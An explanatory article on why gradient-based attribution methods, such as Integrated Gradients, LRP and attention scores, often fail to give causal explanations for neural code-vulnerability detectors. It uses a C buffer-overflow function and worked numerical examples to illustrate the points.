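# Limits of attribution methods as causal explanations of neural model predictions

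## What is being explained when a model flags a piece of code?

Attribution methods are used to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They give each part of a model's input an attribution score, a number that measures how much that part influenced one of the model's outputs. In an image, the parts are usually pixels. In text or program code, they are tokens, which are the words, symbols and fragments that the model reads as single units. Security researchers apply these methods to detectors, models that label a piece of code as vulnerable or not, because a label alone leaves a programmer with a whole function to search, while scores point to particular lines. Whether those lines caused the label, or make the code dangerous, is a causal question, and attribution methods resolve it less often than the highlighted lines suggest.

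The C function below extracts a name from a network packet. The right-hand column shows the kind of map an attribution method produces, with made-up numbers. A score of 1.00 marks the line with the most influence on the detector's output.

```
1  int read_name(const char *packet, size_t len)      0.21
2  {                                                  0.00
3      char name[32];                                 0.34
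4      log_debug("reading name field");               1.00
5      memcpy(name, packet, len);                     0.62
6      return store_name(name, len);                  0.18
7  }                                                  0.00
```

Suppose the detector gives this function a 0.91 probability of being vulnerable and correctly flags it. According to the Linux manual page *memcpy(3)*, `memcpy` copies n bytes from one memory area to another. Here n is `len`, which the function never checks, and the array `name` holds 32 bytes. If `len` is 200, line 5 writes 168 bytes past the end of the array. Yet the highest attribution score is on line 4, which writes a message to a log and plays no part in the overflow.

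Whether the map is wrong depends on what the programmer meant by asking why the detector flagged the function. Understanding the possible meanings requires some background on the bug and the model.

### Vulnerabilities and patches

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures, controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the weakness in `read_name` as *CWE-120*, the "classic buffer overflow", in which a program copies an input buffer to an output buffer without checking that the input fits. Such overflows generally crash the program, and attackers can often use them to run their own code.

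One of MITRE's examples is close to ours. A function copies a string into a 24-byte buffer without checking the string's size, and an overflow may follow if an attacker can influence the string. In our example, if every caller of `read_name` already rejects any `len` above 32, no packet can trigger the overflow, so whether line 5 is exploitable depends partly on code outside the function.

A patch, or fix, is what NIST, in its entry *patch*, describes as a "repair job" for a piece of programming. For `read_name` one added line before the copy would do:

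```
if (len > sizeof(name)) return -1;
```

The cause of the vulnerability, meaning the code or missing code that makes the program exploitable, therefore includes the missing check. That check has no tokens in the input, so it cannot receive an attribution score. Real cases are similar. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in the SerenityOS operating system that parses ZIP files. The function left the file header's signature out of one length check and did not check the lengths of the filename and an extra field, so the program could read beyond its buffer. The fix corrected the first check and added the missing ones. Some patches do more than fix a vulnerability, though. NIST's entry *patch management* covers corrections to functionality as well as to security, and a programmer who repairs a bug may tidy up other code in the same edit.

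### From source text to a probability

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, write a detector as

$$\hat{y} = f(\phi(z); \theta)$$

where $z$ is the source code, $\phi$ turns it into numbers, $f$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for the weights that the model learned in training, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for not.

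The first step is to split the text into tokens. A common scheme, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and merges pairs that often occur together, so that frequent words become one token and rare names become several. For example, `memcpy` might be one token and `read_name` three. Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, and for each index the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Short functions are padded with extra tokens to fill the remaining space, and long ones may be cut off. CodeBERT, a pretrained model that many detectors build on, accepts only the first 510 tokens of a function, as Bian and colleagues note. The input omits any code after that point.

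The network then combines the embeddings, layer by layer, using its weights. In a simple two-class detector the result is a single number called the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A fixed formula squeezes the logit $\ell$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2.3 gives the 0.91 in our example. The detector flags the function if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, say 0.5.

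The weights come from training on labelled examples. Researchers collect functions from before and after security fixes, label the earlier version 1 and the later version 0, and usually add many other functions labelled 0. Training adjusts the weights to shrink a penalty for wrong answers. If the model gives a probability of 0.91, the usual penalty is about 0.09 when the true label is 1 and about 2.4 when it is 0. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) gives extra weight in training to the contrast between a vulnerable function and its own patched version. But in all such function-level training, each label applies to a whole function and doesn't identify the faulty line. Any feature that helps separate the 1s from the 0s will lower the penalty, even if it has nothing to do with security.

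### The gradient as a rate of change

Many attribution methods rest on the gradient, which collects the rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. For input number $i$,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x)}{\delta}$$

for a small step $\delta$, where $e_i$ means that only number $i$ moves. (From here on $f$ stands for the logit or the probability. The final label jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope.) Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, illustrate this with a photograph of a cat. Raise the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233, leave everything else alone, and suppose that the model's score for "cat" falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. The rate of change for that value is then about minus 0.1 percentage points per unit of red. Repeating the test for every pixel would take one run of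 the model each, but a single backward pass through the network yields all the rates together. Training uses the same machinery with the roles switched: it holds the input fixed and asks how the penalty changes with the weights.

The gradient also depends on whether one differentiates the logit or the probability. Adding 0.1 to the logit raises the probability by 0.025 when the probability is 0.5, but by only about 0.008 when it is 0.91. The gradient of the probability can therefore be small just because the detector is already confident.

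Unlike a pixel's color, a token such as `memcpy` cannot be changed slightly. Methods for code instead take the gradient with respect to the numbers in the token's embedding, where a small step usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token. They then combine the results into one score per token. Pintore and colleagues add up the token scores on each line and rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. A dark line is therefore dark only relative to the other lines of the same function, and may have little influence in absolute terms.

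### Three questions in one

The narrowest reading of "why was this flagged?" is "what does the output respond to near this input?" The gradient answers this exactly, but it describes only the best straight-line approximation to the model at one point, which can fail at any distance from that point. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) write that explanations based on gradients at neurons inside a network are only as valid as the local linear approximation and cannot directly supply causal explanations. There is also some doubt about who needs the answer. Mucsányi and colleagues find it "oddly artificial" to ask why a network made its prediction for an input rather than for a minutely altered version of it. A programmer can delete or rewrite a line of code but cannot edit a program by slightly changing an embedding.

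People more often want to know what change to the input would have changed the prediction. This contrastive question asks why P happened rather than some Q, and the Q often goes unstated. In the textbook's example, Elizabeth opened a door. One may ask why she didn't leave it closed, why she opened the door and not the window, or why she opened it and not Michael. Each question needs a different answer. A question about a model needs an equally definite alternative. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far one input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. For line 4, the alternative could be no line, a row of padding tokens, or a log call with another message, and the detector may react differently to each.

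Here, a cause of the prediction is a part of the input that, if changed, would change the model's output. Suppose the model flags code when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5, and deleting line 4 lowers that probability from 0.91 to 0.38. Line 4 is then a cause of the prediction, even if the line is harmless, and the map was right to mark it. If the deletion lowers the probability only to 0.70, the output changes but the code is still flagged. Asking what tipped the decision is therefore stricter than asking what contributed to it, because the change must also remove the flag.

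The programmer who has to repair the function wants to know what makes the code vulnerable. The answer doesn't depend on the detector. The programmer can find it by reading the callers, sending an overlong packet, or adding the length check and testing again. Running the model on altered inputs can't settle the question, because the overflow doesn't happen inside the model.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

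Two terms from the study of causation help separate these questions. An intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value while leaving its other mechanisms unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. If the resulting flame is low, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays where it was. On an ordinary grill, however, *seeing* a low flame is good evidence that somebody turned the knob to low.

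A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur, such as "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare". Many philosophers have tried to define causes this way. The basic idea, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), is that event c caused event e if e would not have occurred without c. Decades of debate have cast doubt on such a simple definition, and a variant of `read_name` shows one reason. If the function held two unchecked copies, repairing either one alone would leave it exploitable, so neither would count as a cause under this definition.

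A small causal diagram can represent the relevant parts for a function that was not in the detector's training data. An arrow means that intervening on the item at its tail can change the item at its head.

```
               ┌──> missing length check ──> label "vulnerable"
source code ───┤
               └──> input (tokens) ────────> prediction


^
training functions and labels ──> weights ───────┘
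```

No causal arrow connects the label to the prediction. When the two agree, it is because both derive from the same source code. An attribution method examines only the arrow from input to prediction. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs the algorithm receives. The two normally coincide, but intervening on an input breaks the link between them, so the result describes the algorithm, whatever the causal relations in the outside world.

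It is easy to confuse a cause of the model's prediction with a cause in the world when the inputs have familiar names. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* with the example of ice cream and drowning. Raising ice cream sales in a model that has learned from the data raises the predicted number of drownings, though ice cream does not cause drowning. They prove that a change in the model reveals a direct cause in the world under certain conditions. In the simplest case, the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, the data must include every relevant variable, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome. A detector that reads one function at a time fails the second condition whenever the function's callers affect the outcome.

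An edit to the program can affect one branch of the diagram without affecting the other. Adding a long comment to `read_name` changes the detector's input and may change its prediction, but the program remains just as exploitable. If we instead leave `read_name` unchanged and add a length check to each of its callers, the overflow can no longer happen, but the detector receives the same tokens and must return the same 0.91.

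A patch inside the function acts on both branches together. Bian and colleagues treat it as an intervention $F$ that turns the vulnerable version $x^+$ into the fixed version $x^- = F(x^+)$, and they define the counterfactual contrast as

$$\Delta_s(x^+) = s(x^+) - s(F(x^+))$$

where $s$ is the detector's probability. A positive value means that the fix lowered the probability, as one would hope. The contrast has an advantage over most counterfactuals in that both versions exist and anyone can run the detector on both. It is not a clean test of a single feature, however. Our patch adds a comparison, a return statement and a dozen or so tokens, and a detector might react to the extra length alone. To separate the two effects, Bian and colleagues pad the vulnerable version with comments until it is as long as the fixed one and compare the versions at equal length.

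The bottom row of the diagram is easy to forget. Mucsányi and colleagues write a prediction as a function of the input and the weights, which are themselves a function of the training data. They warn that the true causes of an output can lie in the training samples and the weights as well as in the input. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) goes back further, to the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how to initialise the weights. Explanations seldom reach that far, partly because doing so takes more computation. Testing a different input takes one run of the finished model, whereas testing a different training set or setting means training the model again.

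Suppose that most of the training functions that call `log_debug` were labeled 1, because they came from one carelessly written project. That would explain why the detector reacts to line 4, and it may be the most useful explanation for whoever maintains the detector. The attribution map does not contain this explanation, because an attribution score takes the weights as given and measures the influence of `log_debug` under them.

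## What does a gradient-based score measure?

Two attribution methods can give very different scores for the same prediction even if neither contains a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods' formulas measure different things.

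### Slopes and contributions

The simplest score is the gradient itself, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, the slope of the output at $x$ as $x_i$ changes. Many tools show only its absolute value, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in $x_i$ but not whether the output rises or falls.

Slopes and contributions are different quantities, and they can correctly rank the same inputs in opposite orders. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put \$50,000 into the first and \$2,000 into the second, the first contributes \$52,500 of the final capital and the second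 only \$20,000. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes local attributions and the contributions relative to a baseline, here an investment of zero, global attributions.

Gradient times input converts slopes into estimated contributions:

$$\text{GradientInput}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the linear model, gradient × input gives exactly \$52,500 and \$20,000. For a curved function, it estimates how much the output would fall by extending the slope at $x$ in a straight line back to $x_i = 0$. The estimate can be badly wrong if the function bends along the way.

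Gradients of deep networks can also vary sharply between neighbouring inputs, which makes the maps noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Sarpong and Commey show that, with many copies, this average is the exact gradient of another model, whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over the noisy neighbourhood. SmoothGrad therefore describes a blurred version of the detector, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of blur. Some implementations average absolute values instead, and the result is then no longer the gradient of the blurred model. For example, a V-shaped function has slope $-1$ on one side of its minimum and $+1$ on the other. At the minimum, the signed average is 0, which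 is the slope of the smoothed V there, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

### A function that levels off

Suppose a detector's output is $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the amount of some suspicious pattern in the code. The output rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. But without the pattern the output would be 0, so the pattern is responsible for the entire output. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call this problem saturation in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient methods.

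SmoothGrad helps only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies land below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is 0.16. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the score is 0.02.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this same function, in the form $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, to motivate a different method. (ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0.) Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance:

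$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

From baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. From baseline 1.5, the slope is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0.

Each score equals the change in the output between baseline and input: $f(2) - f(0) = 1$ and $f(2) - f(1.5) = 0$. With many inputs, the scores share out this change between them:

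$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property, called completeness, holds because adding up slope times distance along a path gives the total change in the function, however the function varies along the way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.4 accounts for 0.4 units of the change in output, whereas a raw gradient of 0.4 doesn't measure a share of that change.

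Completeness also provides a check on the software, which approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. With a single step at $x$ and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient times input. Pintore and colleagues include the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ when they define the method but omit it from their formula for token scores. Read literally, that formula gives an average slope and does not satisfy completeness.

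What completeness does not fix is how the inputs divide the total. Take $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Along the straight line each input gets 0.5. But suppose the path raises $x_1$ first and $x_2$ afterwards. While $x_1$ rises, $x_2$ is still 0 and the output doesn't move, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both divisions are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a sensible reason to prefer it, but it is a convention about fairness and not a discovery about the detector. (The next section covers a theorem on how little completeness guarantees, even together with linearity.)

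### Choosing a baseline for code

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, but code has no obvious equivalent. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no token. They argue that it still works because training tends to make the embeddings of unimportant words small, and so close to zero. Pintore and colleagues mention a sequence of padding tokens as a baseline. Padding tokens occur in the detector's inputs, but probably never 500 of them with no code.

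The choice of baseline changes the difference in logits that the scores must explain. `read_name` had a logit of 2.3. If the detector gives a row of padding a logit of $-1.7$, the scores for that baseline must sum to 4.0. If it gives the zero embedding a logit of 1.3, they must sum to 1.0. The detector and the function are the same in both cases, but the first total is four times the second, and the scores may also be distributed differently across the input.

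Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline with an output near zero. If the output is a probability, this is an input that the detector confidently labels safe, but if the output is a logit, it is one on which the detector is undecided. Developers can also average the scores over many baselines from the training data, which replaces one arbitrary comparison with a mixture of them. With any baseline, an input number that equals its baseline value gets a score of exactly 0, because the distance in the formula is 0.

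### Passing the output back through the layers

DeepLIFT gets a similar result to Integrated Gradients with a single backward pass instead of one for every step. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each internal unit differs between the two runs. Then it works backwards from the difference in the output. Where a layer forms a weighted sum, DeepLIFT gives each incoming unit a share in proportion to how much of the change it contributed. At a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, it replaces the slope with the ratio of the change in the nonlinearity's output to the change in its input.

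In the saturation example, as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input $1 - x$ falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is $(0-1)/(-1-1) = 0.5$. The two minus signs in $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ cancel, so the overall slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the same as Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests, especially on simple models. But its scores may not add up to the change in output in networks that multiply one signal by another, as transformers do in every layer.

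Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output at $x$ and not from a difference. It assigns the whole output to the last unit as its "relevance" and passes that back one layer at a time. For a layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the standard rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

where the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Nonlinear steps pass relevance through unchanged. Apart from $\epsilon$ and the share that the constants $b_j$ absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the final scores sum to the output.

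Those constants can receive much of the relevance. At $x = 2$ in the saturation example, the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1 in front of it. LRP therefore gives all the relevance to the constant and none to $x$. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, this form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it also misses the contribution of an input whose effect has saturated.

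### Attention weights and relevance in transformers

CodeBERT and many other detectors are transformers, which mix information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention unit (a "head") computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares each query with every key and turns the results into weights:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

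Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax makes the weights in each row positive, with a sum of 1. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value in the new representation of token $i$.

A model computes its attention weights during every prediction, so they can be displayed as scores with little extra computation. Pintore and colleagues test one such score, the total attention that each token receives in one layer, alongside Integrated Gradients and a form of LRP. An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector a head mixes in, but the effect on the output also depends on what that vector contains. Suppose a head gives `log_debug` a weight of 0.8 and `memcpy` a weight of 0.2. If their value vectors would add 0.1 and 3.0 to the logit at full weight, they add 0.08 and 0.6 at these weights. Attention ranks `log_debug` first even though `memcpy` adds over seven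 times as much to the logit.

Attention weights are also not specific to a particular output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the same attention map would have to explain both "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". They add that attention leaves out the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have located much of a language model's knowledge. Attention rollout, a popular refinement, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how tokens mix, but it has the same limitations.

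Achtibat and colleagues extend LRP to attention with a method called AttnLRP. At the attention output $O = AV$, AttnLRP divides the relevance among the products in the sum in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the attention weight and half to the value. It passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax using gradient times input, then splits the result equally between query and key. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

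In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that AttnLRP's rules are equivalent to gradient times input with a few altered terms. Halving the gradient at each multiplication, for example, reproduces the equal split. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to compute scores for forecasting models in a single backward pass.

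Splitting a product's score equally between its factors makes the inputs' scores depend on how the multiplications are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, so the method violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs get the same scores. Counterexamples from Sundararajan and colleagues and from You, Zeng and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and the standard LRP rules fail this requirement, although Sarpong and Commey list them as passing. Part of a score may therefore reflect how a programmer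 arranged the multiplications rather than what the detector responds to.

Passing that test is not enough either. You et al. tested four methods on BERT, a language model with the same general design as CodeBERT, by comparing each token's score with the effect of masking that token. On short movie reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for attention rollout and $-0.05$ for Integrated Gradients, the only one of the four that satisfies implementation invariance by design. On longer reviews, the correlation was about 0.25 for both forms of LRP and near zero for the other two. Masking single tokens is an imperfect benchmark, because masking one token changes nothing if another is enough to trigger the prediction. But the results do mean that Integrated Gradients poorly predicts the effect of masking a token, at least in this model.

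In a different test, Arras and colleagues took sentences in which a language model correctly chose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| LRP, attention held constant | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
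| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The plain gradient tied for first place on BERT but was barely better than chance on Llama. AttnLRP did best on Llama, but on GPT-2 ALTI-Logit beat everything else in the table, with a score of 0.87. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families. The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb relied on the subject, which is likely but not certain. The test did not involve code, so it does not rank methods for vulnerability detectors. The results do suggest that a method's success on one detector is a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

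Researchers are still revising the rules. *Revisiting LRP* adds relevance for a token's position in the sequence, which earlier versions ignored, losing part of the total. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so new architectures don't each need their own. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) question whether to start from the gradient. Many modern layers multiply a signal by a gate that depends on the signal, such as $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that also turns a logit into a probability. At $z = 2$ the gate lets through 0.88 of the signal, but the gradient is 1.09 because the gate opens further as $z$ grows. Satkiewicz and colleagues use only the gate's value, 0.88. On three image models, one of them a transformer, replacing gradients with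 their "pullbacks" (which also soften hard on-off gates such as ReLU) gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons.

### From embeddings to lines

All these formulas give a separate score to each input number. A token's embedding has hundreds of numbers, and a programmer wants one score per line of code, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores.

Arras and colleagues list three common ways to turn the gradient for a token's embedding into a single score: sum its absolute values, sum its squares, or take its dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the embedding's dimensions. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for token A and $(0.8, 0)$ for token B. A scores higher by absolute values (1.0 to 0.8), but B scores higher by squares (0.64 to 0.50). If A's embedding is $(1, -1)$ and B's is $(-1, 2)$, the dot products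 are 0 and $-0.8$, so by this score A has no influence and B pushes the output down.

Going from token scores to line scores raises the same problem. The table below uses made-up token scores for three lines of `read_name`, a function whose token scores range from $-0.5$ to $+0.5$.

| | Line 3: `char name[32]` | Line 4: `log_debug` | Line 5: `memcpy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 6 | 8 | 10 |
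| Total of positive scores | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Total of negative scores | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Signed sum | 0.9 | **1.0** | 0.6 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.3 | 1.4 | **3.2** |
| Signed mean per token | **0.15** | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Sum after rescaling tokens to 0–1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | **5.6** |

Each of the three lines ranks first under at least one rule for combining token scores. If the scores keep their signs, the positive and negative ones in the `memcpy` line largely cancel, while taking absolute values counts them all as influence. Averaging favours short lines. Rescaling the scores before summing favours long lines, because a token with no influence then scores 0.5, and ten such tokens add up to 5.

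Pintore and colleagues sum first and rescale afterwards, which keeps the order of lines within a function but can still mislead readers about the zero point. Suppose three lines have totals of $-1$, 0 and 1, and rescaling maps the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. The line with no influence then scores 0.5. The line that scores 0 may be a length check that pushed strongly towards "not vulnerable", but a reader of the map would take it for irrelevant. With absolute values, the same check would tie for the darkest line in the function, and a reader might take it for the bug.

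Only the signed sum preserves completeness. If Integrated Gradients assigns a total of 4.0 to the tokens, the signed line scores also add up to 4.0, and a line that scores 1.0 accounts for a quarter of the net change. This is a good reason to store signed, unscaled scores and apply absolute values or rescaling only for display.

### Adding the same function to every logit

A detector with one logit has one output to differentiate. Many detectors have two, $f_1$ for "vulnerable" and $f_0$ for "not vulnerable", and convert them into a probability with a softmax:

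$$p_1 = \frac{e^{f_1}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_0}}$$

It seems natural to explain a "vulnerable" label with the gradient of $f_1$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show why this is risky. Add any function $g(x)$ to both logits. Every exponential picks up the same factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_1+g}}{e^{f_1+g} + e^{f_0+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_1}}{e^{g}\,(e^{f_1} + e^{f_0})} = p_1$$

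The new detector gives the same probability as the old one for every input. But the gradient of its first logit is $\nabla f_1 + \nabla g$, so we can produce any map by choosing $g$.

Suppose the logit $f_1$ has a slope of 0.2 for `log_debug` and 0.5 for `memcpy`, while the logit $f_0$ has slopes of $-0.1$ and 0.1. Ranking the features by the gradient of $f_1$ puts `memcpy` first. Adding a function $g$ with slopes of 0.9 and 0 to both logits leaves every prediction unchanged, but the slopes of $f_1$ become 1.1 and 0.5, so `log_debug` now ranks first.

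Differentiating the difference $f_1 - f_0$ removes the problem, because $g$ appears in both terms and cancels. In the example, the slopes of the difference are 0.3 for `log_debug` and 0.4 for `memcpy`, both before and after $g$ is added. With two classes, this difference is the single logit that determines the probability, so a one-output detector already computes it. The same remedy works for gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which all use the gradient and have the same defect when applied to only one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the warning to tests that delete parts of an input and measure the change in output. Those tests should track probabilities or accuracy, since a single logit can change when the prediction doesn't.

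Srinivas and Fleuret prove that $g$ can distort gradient maps, but their proof doesn't show how much it distorts the maps of real detectors. They hypothesize that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers still look sensible because a logit also carries information about how typical an input is of its class. Training networks to strengthen this link made the gradient maps clearer, and weakening it made them worse. If detectors behave similarly, the gradient of the "vulnerable" logit may partly reflect what vulnerable functions tend to look like, including features they share with safe ones.

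When a detector predicts the type of weakness, taking the difference requires choosing which two classes to compare. "Buffer overflow" minus "not vulnerable" and "buffer overflow" minus "use after free" (another kind of memory error) are both unaffected by $g$, but they can highlight different lines. For example, a call to `memcpy` might distinguish an overflow from safe code, while the absence of a call to `free` might distinguish it from use after free.

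## When does a score show what caused the prediction?

Anyone with a copy of a trained neural model can measure the exact effect of changing one input number by keeping the others fixed and running the model again. An attribution score shows what caused a prediction if its formula gives the result of the experiment we have in mind. The gradient, for example, gives the effect, per unit of change, of an infinitesimally small change to one input.

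### The network as a causal model

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2019) treats a trained network as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a function that computes each one from its direct causes. The variables are the network's units, and each unit is a function of the units in the layer before. Substituting these functions into one another eliminates the hidden layers and leaves only direct causal links from inputs to outputs. The model assumes that no input causes another, though the inputs may share causes outside the network, such as the programmer who typed them.

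That assumption holds for the detector, which accepts any tokens, so in its causal model line 3 can change while lines 5 and 6 stay the same. This is true even though a programmer who deletes the declaration of `name` in `read_name` has to rewrite every line that uses it. The assumption fails for a network that feeds its outputs back in as later inputs, because an early intervention then changes the later inputs.

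An intervention $do(x_i = \alpha)$ sets input $i$ to $\alpha$. For one particular input $u$, its individual causal effect is

$$\text{ICE}_i(\alpha) = f(u_1, \dots, \alpha, \dots, u_n) - f(u_1, \dots, u_i, \dots, u_n)$$

If we set $\alpha = u_i + \epsilon$, divide the effect by $\epsilon$, and let $\epsilon$ shrink to zero, we get the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$. So each entry of the gradient is the effect, per unit of change, of a tiny intervention on one number with all the others fixed. It needs no baseline or assumption about the training data. As before, though, a tiny change to an embedding is not an edit a programmer can make.

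Individual effects also depend on the values of the other inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the function $f = ab$ with a baseline of $(2, 2)$. Integrated Gradients gives $a$ a score of 3.5 at the input $(3, 5)$ and 51 at $(3, 100)$, although $a$ has risen from 2 to 3 both times. They consider this misleading, and propose an average causal effect that lets the other inputs vary as they do in the data:

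$$\text{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}_i$$

The baseline is the average of the first term over all values $x_i$ might take. For $f = ab$, the first term is $\alpha$ times the average of $b$, so $a = 3$ gets the same score whatever $b$ is.

Whether the average effect is a better measure depends on the question. Lowering $a$ from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 100 at $(3, 100)$ but only by 5 at $(3, 5)$, and someone asking about the first prediction would want to know that. Effects can also cancel in an average. If $b$ is $+1$ in half the data and $-1$ in the other half, the average effect of $a$ is zero even though changing $a$ changes every output. An average causal effect describes how a feature affects a detector's output across many functions, and it may not hold for the one function a programmer is checking.

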